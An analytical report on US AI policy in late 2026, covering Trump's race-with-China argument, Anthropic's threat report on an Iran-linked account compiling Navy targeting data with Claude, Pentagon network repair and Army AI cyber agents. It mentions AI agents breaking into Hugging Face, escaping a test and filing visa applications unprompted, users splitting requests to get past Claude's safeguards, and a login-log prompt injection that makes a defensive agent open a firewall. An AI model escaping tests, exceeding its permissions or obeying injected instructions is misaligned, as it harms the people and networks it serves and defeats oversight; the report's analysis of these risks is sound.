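The midterm elections were about seven weeks away, and Democrats needed to gain only three seats to take the House and four to take the Senate. At an event in the week before Trump spoke at Doonbeg, Barack Obama had told Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, that he would campaign on AI, with a plan for safety, a plan to protect children and a concrete response to job losses. Jeffries then used the executives' appeal in his own call for Congress to act so that "we can slow down."

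Trump also defended data centers despite public opposition to them. In a poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by Fortune, 61 percent of Americans and 54 percent of Republicans opposed a new data center in their community. Trump called data centers the "Golden Goose" and argued that places that resisted them would end up "backwards and poor."

The poll offers little evidence of how people view a slowdown. People often object to a data center because of farmland, water or electricity bills, and someone could oppose one nearby while wanting the United States to beat China. Trump treated the two subjects as one when he wrote of a single conspiracy against "AI and Data Centers."

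Opposition to the AI race crossed party lines. Oliphant's article opens with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders jointly urging the government to slow it. After Democrats won sweeping victories in November, the White House called off a panel that included Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, as Rowe (2026) reports in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*. The election result doesn't clearly reflect voters' views on AI, because they had other reasons to punish Republicans, including an unpopular war with Iran and gas prices 44 percent higher than when the war began.

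### The race argument

Trump never set out his case step by step. Put in order, his remarks amount to this:

1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. Whoever wins AI wins.
3. If the United States slowed down, China would take the lead.
4. The harms that people predict from AI will not happen.
5. If something does go wrong, the government already has the legal powers to deal with it.
6. So the United States should not slow down, and it needs no new rules.

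Amodei accepts much of this, including the view that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states. He disagrees with Trump mainly about whether the harms are real and whether current law can prevent them.

#### How large the lead is

In Dallas, Trump said the American lead was "a year, which is, you know, considered a lot." He did not say what he was measuring or where the figure came from.

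Comparing the models that each country's companies sell might give a different figure from comparing chips and data centers. Companies in both countries may also have better models that they have not released.

Amodei agreed with Trump's first premise, that the United States was ahead. But the one-year lead is only Trump's estimate, and the rest of his argument depends a good deal on how long the lead is.

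#### What winning would mean

"Whoever wins AI wins" is nearly a tautology unless the prize is specified. Trump's own comparisons were economic. 凤凰网 reports that on the call with Huang he predicted AI would be the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. In his 21 September post, he called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

No country gets a permanent lead from oil or an industrial revolution. Britain industrialized first, and other countries caught up. If AI is like that, a country that falls a few months behind will lose sales and some influence, but it can recover them later. The government could then weigh those losses against whatever safety a slowdown provided.

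The slogan makes more sense if AI will soon be able to improve itself so quickly that the first country to have such a system stays ahead permanently. A lead of a few months could then be decisive. But this is the same technology that frightened Coxon and Amodei, and someone who expects it to settle the contest between the United States and China can't easily dismiss the possibility of it getting out of control.

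Someone can consistently hold both views by believing that AI will be that powerful and that its builders will stay in control of it. Trump would then need a reason to believe they will stay in control, but people at the companies building AI, including Hubinger and Pachocki, were saying publicly that they did not yet know how to ensure this.

The Associated Press reported that Trump also thought winning would help address the risks. That is plausible if the main danger is a hostile government using AI against Americans, since a stronger country can defend itself better. Winning does not help if the danger is an AI system that nobody controls, because an American system of that kind would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one.

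#### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

This is the strongest part of Trump's case, at least against a slowdown that China does not join. If the United States slowed to half its pace and China kept going as before, a three-month lead would be gone in six months, and the slowdown would have delayed the next American advances by only three months. With a one-year lead, the slowdown could last two years and delay them by one year.

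A shorter lead would therefore strengthen the race argument, though it would contradict what Trump said. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and even a full year's lead would provide only one year unless something also slowed China.

The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling advanced chips to China and had arranged for the government to take a share of the revenue, Fortune reports. Companies train AI models on these chips, so the sales probably help China catch up. There may be good reasons for them, but if Trump refuses to slow American companies because their lead over China matters so much, he should be at least as reluctant to let China buy chips that could help close it.

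Sacks's advice that the companies slow down on their own also fits badly with the argument. Stanciuc points out that the firms behind the appeal build most of the frontier models the United States is using to race China. If they took Sacks's advice, the country would lose as much ground as it would under a formal agreement. Sacks seems to have objected more to the rules than to the loss of speed.

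#### An agreement that included China

If both countries slowed down, China would not gain on the United States, and its lag, measured in time, might even grow. If China is three months behind and both countries drop to half speed, China would need six months to reach the point where the United States is today. A ceiling on how capable models may become would let China keep advancing until both countries reached it. Amodei instead asked for a limit on the rate of progress, which would keep the gap open.

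The race argument, as Trump put it, is an argument against the United States slowing down alone. Coxon was too hopeful in thinking that "mutual slowing" should be easy to arrange. China had already called the American executives' proposal a Cold War tactic, and each side would need a way to check that the other was not secretly training stronger models.

On 26 September, just after a three-day summit in Washington with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

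That is a sensible reason not to share technology. It is a weaker reason to reject an agreement on pace, which two countries could make without combining their research, although inspectors might learn some secrets while checking compliance. The argument also depends on the United States having a large lead. If the lead were only a few months, the United States would have less to protect by staying out and more to gain from an agreement that slowed its rival.

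#### Whether the harms are a hoax

Trump's main evidence, which he gave on 21 September, was that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had said everyone would be dead in twelve years because of global warming. He did not identify these people. He also claimed that the planet was cooling, and Raw Story noted that NASA says it is not. The warnings he was answering came from Amodei, Altman, Musk and researchers at their companies. Even if some of them had once made a bad climate forecast, that would be little evidence about whether anyone can control an AI system.

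Trump's doubts about the extinction forecasts themselves were better founded, because no one has a reliable way to calculate such a probability. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade was "not unreasonable," according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). That figure and Hubinger's similar one are informed judgments, not measurements. But Trump's "things that won't happen" is also a forecast, and a far more confident one. Even someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent should want precautions.

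Trump also called "all other things bad" a "hoax," but some bad things had already happened. In July, for example, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Stanton worried that AI agents would break into badly maintained networks, and one can share that worry while thinking that robots will never take over the world.

#### Whether existing powers are enough

In a post on 14 September, Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

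He had an example from June 2026, when the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar calls this the government's "kill switch" and adds that the government had to use export-control law because the country had no safety law written for AI.

The ban shows that the government can act quickly against a model it already knows about. It also shows that the administration took at least one AI danger seriously three months before the president called such fears a hoax. Finding out about a dangerous model is harder. In another executive order that June, Trump told national security agencies to develop tests of advanced models' cyber capabilities, but he let companies decide whether to show the government a model before releasing it. He had revoked an order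 by President Biden on AI oversight in January 2025. A company can also have trouble with a model it has not released, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped from a test.

Criminal law has a different weakness, because prosecutors usually act after the damage is done. That is often good enough for fraud or a stolen database, since the threat of punishment deters people and courts can order compensation. Prosecution would be of little use after a botnet had taken over the internet, and of no use after human extinction.

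On the 15th, Garekar reported that Trump planned to call AI executives to a meeting within days. By the end of the month, Trump had signed an accord of voluntary commitments with their companies. Before that, he had praised himself more than any other safeguard. Hubinger's estimate extends to 2036, years after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

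## The CBS News report on AI and attacks on US forces

On the afternoon of 16 September, a day before the Post story, CBS News published Lauren Fichten's *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026), which covers a different military danger. The headline attributes the claim to "experts." The article begins with a case that Anthropic had made public six days earlier, in which an account linked to Iran used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to target American naval forces. The United States was at war with Iran at the time.

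In military usage, *targeting* means identifying and locating forces so that someone can attack them, by any means, though most readers would take targeting a ship to mean attacking it. The account did this preparatory work, and Anthropic does not report that an attack followed. Most of what the account gathered was public information, which patching the Pentagon's networks would not have hidden. The headline could still make readers think of hacking, because so much of that month's news about AI was about break-ins.

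### What the account gathered

The case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published on 10 September, the day Stanton spoke. It is 154 pages long, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran used Claude to target US Navy, Israeli individuals*, and covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so the report doesn't show how often people misuse Claude.

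In the naval case, the user had Claude help write a program that collected public information about US naval forces in the region and tracked their positions. The results went into what Anthropic calls "targeting handbooks." They included the names of American personnel, taken from captions on public military photographs, and the identifying codes that ships and aircraft broadcast. There were also scripts for finding commercial satellite images and a list of public websites that reveal naval movements.

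The user also had Claude catalog known vulnerabilities in equipment found on ships, such as satellite terminals and industrial controls. Anthropic banned the account, built tools to detect similar activity and shared its findings with government authorities.

Anthropic described the user only as an "Iran-nexus threat actor," but some news headlines were more specific. *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026) names Iran itself, and The Jerusalem Post's headline names Tehran. A state connection is likely, because the same account was developing software for Iranian state systems, including part of a domestic surveillance platform. That doesn't establish who wanted the handbooks, since a contractor could have made them on request or in the hope of selling them.

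IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) is more specific than the evidence in another way. Schuler points out in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (2026) that Anthropic did not say which ships, bases or operating areas the user was interested in.

The most important unanswered question is whether any military operation used the material. IANS writes that this is unclear, according to the threat report. This fairly describes the evidence, but Anthropic doesn't raise the question in its account of the case. IANS then describes recent Iranian attacks on American destroyers and on the headquarters of the Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, which could lead readers to connect the attacks with the handbooks. Anthropic reports no such connection, and Iran could have found the headquarters on public maps without using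 Claude.

Anthropic doesn't give dates for the case either. The war began on 28 February, about three months into the period the threat report covers, so the user may have done some or all of the work before it.

These outlets all retold Anthropic's account, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The company had mixed motives for publishing it. Admitting that its product helped someone track the US Navy was embarrassing, but catching the user made the company look vigilant.

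### Why patching would not hide a ship

Suppose a warship leaves port. Someone on shore posts a photograph of it, a hobbyist logs the aircraft flying from its deck, and the Navy publishes a captioned picture of the crew a week later. An adversary can combine these to learn roughly where the ship has been and who is aboard, without accessing a military computer. Even if the Pentagon had installed every patch on the day it came out, this information would still be public.

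Ceder's article on the case shows how ordinary such information is. It includes an official Navy photograph, taken the day before, with a caption naming an aircraft carrier and the military region where it was sailing. The caption would not help anyone aim a missile, because the region is enormous, but it does narrow the search for the ship.

The problem also predates the current models. A hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) records a warning that foreign intelligence services and criminals could harvest data about military personnel's movements and daily routines. It mentions fitness apps that had accidentally revealed the locations of sensitive bases.

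The Navy can respond by delaying photographs or leaving names out of captions, and sailors can turn off location sharing. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in August Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao urged all Navy personnel and their families to tighten their security because of terrorism, drones and online threats. Such advice is hard to enforce among hundreds of thousands of people, and it does nothing about commercial satellites or strangers with cameras.

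Breaking into a military network is a different task because it requires a way in, such as a stolen password or an unpatched machine. Anthropic found that the hackers in its threat report mostly used familiar methods of this kind, but AI let them work much faster, in some cases going from first access to large-scale theft within hours. Better maintenance would remove many of these ways in.

The research on shipboard equipment involves both dangers. A handbook might help an adversary find a ship, and a flaw in the ship's satellite terminal might let them disrupt its communications or get into its systems. The vulnerabilities were already known, and patches usually exist for such flaws, so the upkeep that Stanton wanted could make much of this research useless. A successful attack also takes much more than a list of flaws. Anthropic does not report that the user tried to exploit any of them,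 or that the ships had the vulnerable versions installed.

Hacking can also help an adversary locate people, even if the hacked computers have no military connection. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group the company links to Russian espionage broke into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It combined hotel records with data stolen from guests' devices to focus on people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. An American officer staying at such a hotel would face the same risk, however well the Pentagon protected its own computers.

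### Was it "easier than ever"?

To judge the headline's claim, one would want to compare what the user achieved with Claude to what they could have done without it. Anthropic calls this difference *uplift* and considers an operation's speed, scale and depth when estimating it. Anthropic gives no estimate for the naval case.

Schuler notes that much of the information was already public and that Claude helped automate collecting, analyzing and packaging it. The list of websites that reveal naval movements supports him, because people were already gathering and publishing such information there. An experienced analyst with a web browser could probably have compiled a similar handbook, but it would have taken longer.

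That extra time matters, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a set of tests published on the same day as the threat report. The paper argues that the cost of analysts' labor has protected people and facilities more than secrecy has. If AI does this work cheaply, a small group can attempt what once took an intelligence agency, and an agency can search data it never had the staff to read.

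In one test, models received invented social media posts and had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people were of interest. A typical file contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours to read. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. At those speeds, an analyst could read three files in a working day, while one copy of the model could assess about 130 in 24 hours.

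In another test, models had to work out where 6,000 outdoor photographs were taken, using only what was visible in them. Anthropic compared the results with published scores from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a street scene.

| Model or group of players | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
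| GeoGuessr Champion players (top 0.01%) | 151 km | No figure |
| GeoGuessr Master players | 174 km | No figure |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold players | 1,714 km | No figure |

The comparison with people is rough because the players saw different pictures and could turn and move around in the scene. Still, the best models probably perform as well as the strongest players, and anyone with access can run them on thousands of photographs.

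These results don't show how much help the Iranian account received. According to the threat report, none of its cases involved Mythos-class models, except one in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities. So the naval user had a weaker model than the top two in the table.

Finding a ship at sea also differs from recognizing a street. A destroyer traveling at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometers in an hour, so yesterday's satellite image is of little use for aiming a missile at it. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests mostly resemble searches for people in large cities and that it has not tested locating someone in near-real time on a battlefield. The social media posts in the tests were also synthetic and somewhat repetitive.

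The headline is therefore probably right about the research that comes before an attack. AI has made it easier to find, sort and combine public information, which helps an adversary learn who is stationed where and which sites are worth watching. There is much less evidence that AI has made it easier to hit a moving warship, which still requires current sensor data and a weapon that can get through the ship's defenses.

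Small groups probably gain more from AI than states do. Iran already has intelligence services, so AI mostly saves them time. The threat report also describes a team in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop missile guidance. The team's one known rocket test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. But with Claude, the team could attempt work that would otherwise have required engineers it may not have had.

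### What the ban stopped

Banning the account cut off its access to Claude but could not erase any handbooks the user had already saved. The collection program may also still work without Claude. Anthropic does not say how far the work had gone or how long it had continued before the company noticed.

Other cases in the threat report show that a ban can do little once someone has a finished product. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service, then installed it on local computers with a local AI model. Anthropic says closing his account did not affect the system. The Yemeni team had already built simulation tools that worked offline. In a third case, Anthropic and its partners shut down a network that gave virus researchers covert access to Claude, but its operator was back within days.

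Companies also have trouble recognizing this kind of work. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the user split the job into small pieces that looked harmless. Collecting public photographs and ship identifiers already looks harmless because journalists and hobbyists do it too. A company may have to see many requests together to tell what they are for.

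The user could also have chosen an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot withdraw it. Anthropic tested two from Chinese developers, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, and found that open-weight models typically performed between its Sonnet and Mythos-class models. The cases in the threat report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so an open-weight model might have worked about as well for the naval user.

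One test supports this. Anthropic gave models a week of old Twitter posts from each of 1,697 people and asked where those people lived. What people had chosen to post made more difference than using a stronger model. The best Claude model had a median error of 20 kilometers, compared with 26 for Kimi K3 and 31 for GLM 5.2. Of the 135 people whom at least one model reliably placed within a kilometer of home, 95 had revealed where they lived by mentioning something like a street, a dormitory or a named venue.

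Open-weight models fell further behind on harder engineering. When Anthropic had models write software to steer a simulated attack drone into a vehicle, Claude Opus 5's software hit the vehicle in 20 percent of launches and Kimi K3's in 1.6 percent. Gathering public information about a fleet is much more like the Twitter test than the drone test.

The safeguards on closed models do have some effect. Several users in the threat report went to considerable trouble to hide their locations and get around Anthropic's restrictions, which suggests that they preferred Claude to the free alternatives. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes a case in which Claude refused to help with dangerous virus research, and the platform that the researchers were using sent the requests to a rival company's model with weaker safeguards. The researchers still got help, but from a model that had been their second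 choice.

Basu also says that AI companies have begun to resemble intelligence agencies, because they can see some threats while people are still preparing them. If the naval user had run an open-weight model on his own computers, Anthropic would have had no account to ban and nothing to pass on to the government.

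## The proposal to repair the networks

The Pentagon can repair its own computers, though it cannot take an open-weight model away from an attacker. Two outside experts in the Post story wanted it to make those repairs soon. They were responding to the problem Stanton had described, unlike Trump and the AI executives.

Michael Horowitz, who directs the defense program at the Council on Foreign Relations, called modernizing the networks "a pretty urgent priority," according to Raw Story. He warned that adversaries could exploit the delay to steal military data and disrupt American defenses. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said that AI now lets attackers combine minor flaws into major breaches, which only elite hackers could do before.

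Stanton had already discussed combining flaws, and Leiserson added that more people could now do it. As with targeting, small groups probably gain more from this than states, which already had skilled hackers.

The Post's experts also considered this danger "more immediate" than the debate over human extinction, according to Raw Story's summary, or more important, according to Anadolu's. The claim that it is more immediate is easy to defend, because the flaws already exist and people can want them fixed without accepting a forecast about superintelligence.

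It is harder to show that the networks are more important. Extinction would be so much worse than any breach that even a small chance of it could matter more. Someone who puts the networks first has to believe that the chance is tiny or that no one can do much about it. Neither Horowitz nor Leiserson makes this comparison in the remarks Raw Story quotes.

### What the auditors found

To support the experts' case, Raw Story cites a 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Raw Story says that two of 24 Pentagon IT programs had no cybersecurity risk strategy and four lacked plans for stronger defenses. Both numbers are in GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), but those programs are only a small part of what Stanton defends.

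The 24 are business programs, which handle things like pay, health care, contracts and warehouse stock. GAO chose them because the Pentagon had listed them as major investments, so they are not a random sample of Pentagon systems. GAO sent each program office a questionnaire in September 2024 and followed up until March 2025. It checked only some of the answers against documents and interviews.

Two programs had no approved cybersecurity strategy, although Pentagon rules require one. Raw Story leaves out that this was an improvement. GAO had found ten major business programs without a strategy in 2022, and six in both 2023 and 2024.

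The "stronger defenses" are zero trust, the approach DISA had already adopted with Thunderdome. The Pentagon wants all its organizations to reach its zero trust targets by the end of September 2027. Four programs had no plans to adopt it, though one was relying on a larger organization's strategy. GAO lists the other 20 as implementing zero trust in its summary table, but says in the body of the review that six of them only planned to. So ten of the 24 were not yet implementing it, which is worse than the figure Raw Story reported.

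None of this shows how well the Pentagon maintains its networks. GAO did not evaluate the content of the strategies, and a program with an approved strategy could still be running servers that lack years of patches. The answers also predate the AI models that worried Stanton in September 2026. The review is good evidence that some large programs had neglected required planning. Stanton's own statement is better evidence that the military has neglected its networks as a whole, because he is responsible for them and had little to gain from saying so.

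### Why repair is slow

The experts in the Post story expected the repairs to take a long time, i24NEWS reports. One reason is money. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026), Republican Senator Mike Rounds said that the Pentagon's IT budgets had "long served as the bill payer" for other priorities, and that this had left a *technical debt*, or backlog of postponed upgrades, "of historic proportions."

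That was in March, six months before Stanton's speech. The Post mentioned weapons in particular, while Rounds spoke more generally of "near-term priorities." But weapons could easily take priority, because a new missile is visible and has supporters in Congress, while few people notice a missing patch until someone exploits it.

Stanton testified at the same hearing and sounded much more confident than he had in September. When Rounds asked how modernization was going, Stanton described undersea cables, extra fiber capacity and satellite links that give forces an alternative if one connection fails. He did not mention postponed maintenance in the open session, though a classified session followed. Spare connections are valuable in a war, but they do not stop an intruder who has already logged in.

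It is hard to say how much money the repairs have received. The Pentagon requested about $64.1 billion for IT and cyber activities in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, but that covers far more than overdue maintenance. The 24 business programs accounted for $10.9 billion of planned spending over three years. Fourteen of them reported budget constraints, more than reported any other problem. In the open part of the March hearing, neither Stanton nor Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said how much the repairs would cost. The president's 2027 budget request was nearly two months late at the time.

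The second difficulty is that old systems have to keep running while engineers build their replacements, and more money would not change that. The Pentagon's database of who is entitled to military benefits and health care began in 1978, and one of its warehouse systems dates from 1992. The Pentagon aims to retire or move every outdated business system by its planned date, but it did so for only 40 percent of them in fiscal 2023 and 67 percent in 2024. Seven of the programs GAO reviewed had fallen behind schedule since January 2023, by a median of 15 months.

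In March the networks were also supporting a war with Iran. Stanton told the senators that his staff met every day to work out what was still running, what needed fixing and how to route around problems.

Even a good repair can do harm. For example, an update might make a server reject an old form of encryption that attackers can break. If some field radios could use only that form, they would lose contact as soon as the update was installed. This is the kind of accident Stanton had in mind when he spoke of an infantryman cut off in combat. A careful administrator would upgrade the radios first, but would have to know about them.

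The Pentagon does not always know what it has. Davies told the senators that a new cloud-computing contract would help Stanton's team because "we're going to know where all of the cloud compute is," which suggests that Pentagon officials did not know this in March.

The Pentagon is also short of people to do the work. In Vincent (2026), *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*, Mark Gorak, who works on the cyber workforce in Davies's office, says the department lacks 24,000 people out of a total of about 240,000.

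### What the Pentagon did

The two best-known Army projects began before Stanton's speech, so they were not responses to it. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April to develop AI agents for network operations. The task force started with nearly a dozen people, led by a colonel. In October the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks against intruders.

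The agents train in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a computing environment where mistakes do no harm. People check their work, retrain them and then let them operate in the Army's part of the network. Eubank said none had "strayed to this point," which he credited to tight limits on what they could do. That is encouraging, but he did not say how many agents there were or how long they had been running. Straying can also go unnoticed. DefenseScoop's report on Stanton's speech noted that Anthropic had missed its fourth cybersecurity incident when it first reviewed its records.

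The more ambitious Project Griffin is a pilot program for agents that would read data from sensors across the Army's network and respond to attacks automatically, because people are too slow. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists changing firewall settings and patching vulnerabilities among the agents' tasks. The Army wanted agents that could tell real attacks from false alarms and keep a record of everything they did. It also wanted a master kill switch and an undo function, and it was worried about the cost of running the agents.

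Raw Story wrote on 17 September that the Pentagon was "now seeking proposals" for Griffin, but the deadline had passed on 27 August. More than 100 companies applied, and the Army cut the list to ten and then to two. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reported on 28 October that the Army had picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. Choosing two companies within about two months is quick for the Pentagon, but it does not show that the agents work.

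*Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes another Army project, which would use AI to examine companies' code in an isolated environment so that the Army could approve new software faster. This might help the Army replace old programs sooner, but it does not patch the ones it already has.

Davies had set out a broader plan in March. She wanted to modernize the network's infrastructure and software, monitor security continuously rather than work through checklists, and improve training. She also wanted parts of the Pentagon that adopt the same software to be able to rely on each other's security test results, which she said are hard to reuse at present. Senator Jacky Rosen warned that if the work went too fast, one piece of bad code could copy itself across the system before anyone caught it. Davies agreed and said that automated code scanning would help.

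On 10 September, the day of Stanton's speech, *'We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,' Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026) reported that Davies also wanted to use the department's skilled people "in a much more effective way." In November, Gorak announced that AI would become a required part of training for every cybersecurity role.

| Measure | Latest reported position | Stage |
|---|---|---|
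| Thunderdome, the Pentagon's zero trust system | Stanton said in March that it was expanding to more defense agencies | In use |
| Task Force Lexington | Agents were working in the Army's part of the network by October | In use, in narrow roles |
| Project Griffin | The Army had picked two companies by 28 October | Pilot; companies chosen |
| Project Gatekeeper | The Army was preparing to launch it in mid-October | Announced |
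| Davies's modernization plan | She outlined it to the Senate in March | Plan, with some work under way |
| AI training for cyber staff | Gorak announced it on 17 November | Announced |

Most of the newer measures concern AI agents or training, but Stanton complained about patches and upgrades that nobody had installed. Griffin could help if its agents become reliable enough to install patches across the Army. The share of military computers with every current patch, and whether that share was rising, would be a better sign of repair. Eubank and Gorak gave no such figure in the remarks DefenseScoop reported.

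### Stanton's conditions for AI agents

In his speech, Stanton explained his condition that operators understand an agent before they release it. He asked, "Can you code? Do you understand sequence, selection and iteration?" Those three terms refer to carrying out steps in order, choosing between them and repeating them, which are the basic elements of a program. He also asked whether operators understood *ports and protocols*, the numbered channels through which computers accept connections and the rules they follow to communicate. He said anyone who answered no lacked the fundamentals.

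Eubank said that his command treats agents like human operators, who start with basic permissions, and that it plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as they learn. That makes an agent's record a reason to trust it. But a good record alone would not meet Stanton's condition, because an agent can behave well for months without anyone understanding why, and then do something unexpected when circumstances change. Eubank's practice of having people check each task would go some way toward meeting the condition, provided the checkers understand the work and the checks continue as the limits loosen.

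Griffin's controls do not fully meet it either. Suppose an agent blocks a connection that troops are using in combat. The undo function can restore the connection, but the troops may have been without their radios for ten minutes before anyone realizes why. Requiring a person to approve every change would prevent many such accidents but give up much of the speed that the Army wants from agents. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents act alone on office computers, for example, and require approval for changes to anything that carries combat communications. Trying changes on a digital copy of the network, as Stanton suggests, would also help if the copy included the radios.

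The new training rule could support Stanton's condition or weaken it. Gorak wants to hire people by testing them on realistic tasks, with AI to help and a time limit too short to meet without it. This should find people who can get work done, but someone could pass by relying on AI for the fundamentals that Stanton wants operators to know. That will depend on whether candidates also have to explain what the AI did.

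### Whether hurried adoption creates new weaknesses

Three days before Stanton's speech, Michael Aaron Cody argued in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) that the military was adopting AI too quickly to keep it secure. He was writing about GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial chatbots. It had attracted more than 1.7 million users since December 2025, and the Pentagon had just added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to it.

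Cody worried mainly about carelessness. He cited research finding that people often tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person or write on a questionnaire. He argued that as staff get used to uploading files and saving projects, some will share things they shouldn't, and training will not stop all of them. This is plausible given the platform's size. If only one in 10,000 of its 1.7 million users made a serious mistake each year, there would still be 170.

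His evidence is weaker on how much AI adds to the problem. In one of his examples, military enthusiasts posted restricted documents on a video game's forums to win arguments about weapons, but they did so without using a chatbot. He also conceded that the military's AI rollout had not yet caused a catastrophic breach. Chatbots for office work are also different from agents that defend a network, so his article is not an argument against Griffin in particular.

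But one of his points applies to Griffin: "Every new AI capability creates another thing that has to be defended." *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official with the same concern, who feared "a bunch of agents roaming around" with vulnerabilities of their own. If adversaries attacked those agents, the official said, "now we're exposed."

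For example, a defensive agent might read the record of failed logins to look for signs of an attack. Anyone on the internet can add to that record by typing into the login page. An attacker could type an instruction to open the firewall, and a badly designed agent might follow it. The attacker could then use the agent's powers without finding an unpatched machine. The Army can reduce this danger by limiting what each agent may change, but tighter limits also leave the agent less able to stop an attack.

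## What became of the full-speed stance by December

At the end of September, Trump was still refusing to slow AI down. By early December, his administration had agreed to talks with China, signed a safety accord with six AI companies and given them dates for carrying it out. None of this limited how fast the companies could improve their models. The closest thing to a limit was a reported request that two of them pause their cryptography research, but the government disputed the reports.

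Oversight does not have to slow AI companies down. Whether it does depends on what happens to a company that fails a test, just as a car inspection slows a driver down if a failed test keeps the car off the road.

### The agreement with China

China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

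*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching announcements from the two governments. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026," and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026." The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence," Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the State Council kept the usual term. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on models, chips or training.

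The headline of that article compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American power company, Washington would have to decide whether China had attacked, and Beijing could use the channel to explain that the agent had escaped from a test. That might prevent a dangerous mistake, but companies in both countries could keep building agents at the same speed. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not limit weapons either, and they took another nine years to agree to cap missile launchers.

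Trump did not treat the agreement as a step toward slowing down. His remark about not "putting on brakes" came on 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended.

### The accord

Three days later, the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In the one-page accord, they accepted "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*"

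Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

The accord resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, in which outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, but it leaves out his second step, a limit on the rate of progress. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start." David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Sacks had more reason than Amodei to be satisfied, since he had wanted the companies to look after their own models without new rules.

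### The task force and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to deal with AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He called it the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the vice chairs.

An incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A model that the company was testing had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility." *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning and describes the first official meeting, on 15 October, where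 the officials adopted a charter that gives them 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period would end on 12 February 2027.

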